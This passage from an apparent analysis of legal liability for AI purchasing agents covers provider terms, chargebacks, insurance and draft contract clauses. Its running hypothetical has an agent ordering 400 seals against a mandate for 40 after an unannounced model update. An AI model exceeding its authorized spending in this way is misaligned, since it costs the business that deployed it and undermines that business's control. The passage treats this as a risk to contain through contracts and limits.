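Suppose the agent costs the company 20 cents per order, or $2,000 a year. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company could then recover at most $2,000 of a $50,000 loss. It might well recover nothing, because Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and does not warrant that outputs are accurate, so a wrong order may not breach the contract. The terms also exclude liability for lost production and the cost of substitute goods, which are the main losses when a pump sits idle without the right seal. Anthropic promises to defend business customers against third-party claims only when those claims concern intellectual property.

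Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) warn users that actions may not "operate as you intended" and allow Anthropic to modify the service without notice. The figures for OpenAI come from ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-generated summary by a website that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes a clause, dated January 1, 2026, that exempts gross negligence and wilful misconduct from the limits on liability. A customer might argue that releasing an untested update to purchasing agents was grossly negligent, but courts require much more than an ordinary mistake to find gross negligence.

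Providers have a good argument for such caps. A provider that earns 20 cents per order can't cover an expected loss of $6.50 per order unless it raises its price more than thirtyfold. It also can't see whether a customer has set a spending limit, so it would have to charge careful customers for the losses of reckless ones. But this argument doesn't justify applying the same cap to losses caused by an unannounced update, since the provider decides whether to test the update and whether to tell anyone about it.

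The Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts may refuse to enforce disclaimers that put all responsibility on the user if they find them grossly unfair. Frankfurt Kurnit points out that agreements between businesses don't bind consumers or regulators. But a company that accepted standard business terms should expect to bear nearly all the loss.

### Disputed payments and insurance

A company that paid by card can ask its bank to reverse the payment, usually on the grounds that nobody authorized it, the goods never arrived or they differ from the description. None of these grounds applies when the company's own agent orders 400 seals and they arrive as described. US credit card law counts a purchase as unauthorized only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and a company that gives its agent a card will struggle to show that.

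The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) quotes Jodie Kelley, head of the Electronic Transactions Association, who told Congress in January 2026 that many existing principles, including authorization and liability, apply to agents. The payments industry has not asked for separate rules. Under the existing principles, who pays depends on the records of what the company authorized. An action log may prove that the company authorized the agent to buy, while a signed mandate for 40 seals is evidence that it did not authorize 400. If the contract is valid, the supplier can sue for the price even after the bank reverses the payment.

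When an agent makes a purchase on its own, someone still has to pay for it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), which reports an analysis by the firm Gamma Law, explains that courts can't order software to pay damages, so a user, developer or platform operator has to pay.

Insurance can help only if the policy covers this kind of loss. Ordinary liability insurance pays when a business injures other people or damages their property, so it would not cover seals that the company bought by mistake. Some insurers have added exclusions for generative AI, while others have begun to sell separate cover for AI errors. The company should ask whether a policy covers its own mistaken purchases and what it would have to prove to claim. A policy that pays only when the agent performs worse than it did in an agreed test would cover losses from an update that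 made the agent less reliable, but not losses from errors at its usual rate.

The insurer also has to protect itself against correlated claims. It may limit its total payout for any one event to, say, $10 million. If a single update then causes its customers $500 million of losses, they will recover 2% of that. A company can't assume that its cover will pay in full when everyone claims at once.

### Terms for delegated purchases

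The company needs agreements with both the provider and the supplier. A small customer can rarely change a large provider's standard terms, although Anthropic's allow amendments that both sides sign. It has a better chance with a supplier that wants its business or a smaller firm that sells a finished purchasing agent. The terms could be as plain as this:

| Subject | Other party | Draft |
|---|---|---|
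| Updates | Provider | You will tell us 14 days before you change the model, its default settings, its standing instructions or the software that runs it. You may make an emergency repair at once if you tell us within a day. |
| Migration | Provider | You will keep the old version running for 60 days after you offer a new one, so that we can test both. |
| Unannounced changes | Provider | You will pay up to $50,000 for our losses from a change you did not announce, and up to a year's fees for other errors. |
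| Repeated orders | Supplier | You will carry out orders with the same key only once. If we ask about a key, you will answer within an hour. If you tell us you have no such order, you will refuse it if it arrives later. |
| Limits on the agent | Supplier | Our agent may order up to $5,000 at a time and $10,000 a week. It may not change the delivery address. Anything else needs confirmation from a named employee. |
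| Records | Both | Each of us will keep records of every order for a year, and share those about a disputed order within five days. |
| Disputes | Supplier | We will report a wrong quantity or price within two working days of your confirmation, and any other mistake within 30 days of when we could have found it. |

Providers could limit the notices to changes that measurably alter results on their own tests. This would address their likely objection that they change their serving software constantly and that customers would soon ignore so many notices. Providers can't give advance notice of accidental faults, so they should also have to report these when they find them. Anthropic already gives business customers 30 days' notice of new prices and terms, but the document containing that commitment doesn't cover model updates.

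Keeping an old model available is expensive because it occupies chips that could serve the new one. Testing the new model while the old one is still available also can't rule out rare disasters. In a test of 60 orders, the company has only a 0.6% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 10,000 orders. It can still find out that the new model handles ordinary orders worse, but it has to rely on its spending limits to contain losses from rare errors.

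The $50,000 promise exposes the provider to correlated claims. If it makes the same promise to 1,000 customers, one bad update could cost it $50 million. It will probably want to cap the total for each update, perhaps at $10 million, which would leave each customer with $10,000 if all of them claimed in full. The clause would still give the provider a strong reason to announce its changes. Some providers may announce everything in vague terms, so the clause should require the notice to describe what changed.

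A supplier that takes orders by email can't handle keys or answer automatic queries, and a customer that buys 40 seals at a time can't make it build a new system. But the supplier could agree to call before it fills a second order with the same purchase order number. Even a supplier that accepts keys may need to adapt its software, because to refuse a late order it must record the order's key before the order arrives. Unless the supplier promises to refuse late orders, the customer can't safely order elsewhere while a delayed request may still get through.

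Limits on the agent can delay an urgent order. If a pump breaks at 2 a.m. and the replacement costs $7,000, the order has to wait until the named employee answers the phone. The limits also apply to each supplier separately, so an agent that buys from five suppliers could spend $50,000 a week without exceeding any limit. The company also needs to limit total spending from its payment account.

Both sides may hesitate to keep full records, since the company's prompts can reveal rival suppliers' prices and either side's logs may prove that it was at fault. They can give the records to a neutral arbitrator instead of each other, and agree that if one side has lost its records, the arbitrator may assume the missing records supported the other side. *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, from the arbitration provider AAA-ICDR, raises the case where nobody can explain what an agent agreed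 to or on whose authority. Logs help only if both sides can read them, and the Center for Data Innovation warns that audit-trail standards have not yet been updated for AI-generated logs. The parties should therefore agree for themselves what the logs must contain, including the order as sent and received, the mandate, the model version and any approval.

A short time limit for disputes suits errors visible in the confirmation, such as 400 seals instead of 40. It would be unfair when a seal looks right but turns out not to fit when someone repairs the pump six months later. The draft allows more time for such hidden mistakes, but the supplier then can't treat a sale as final for months and may charge more for it. The parties could agree on a maximum of one year, after which the company bears the loss unless the supplier knew about the mistake.
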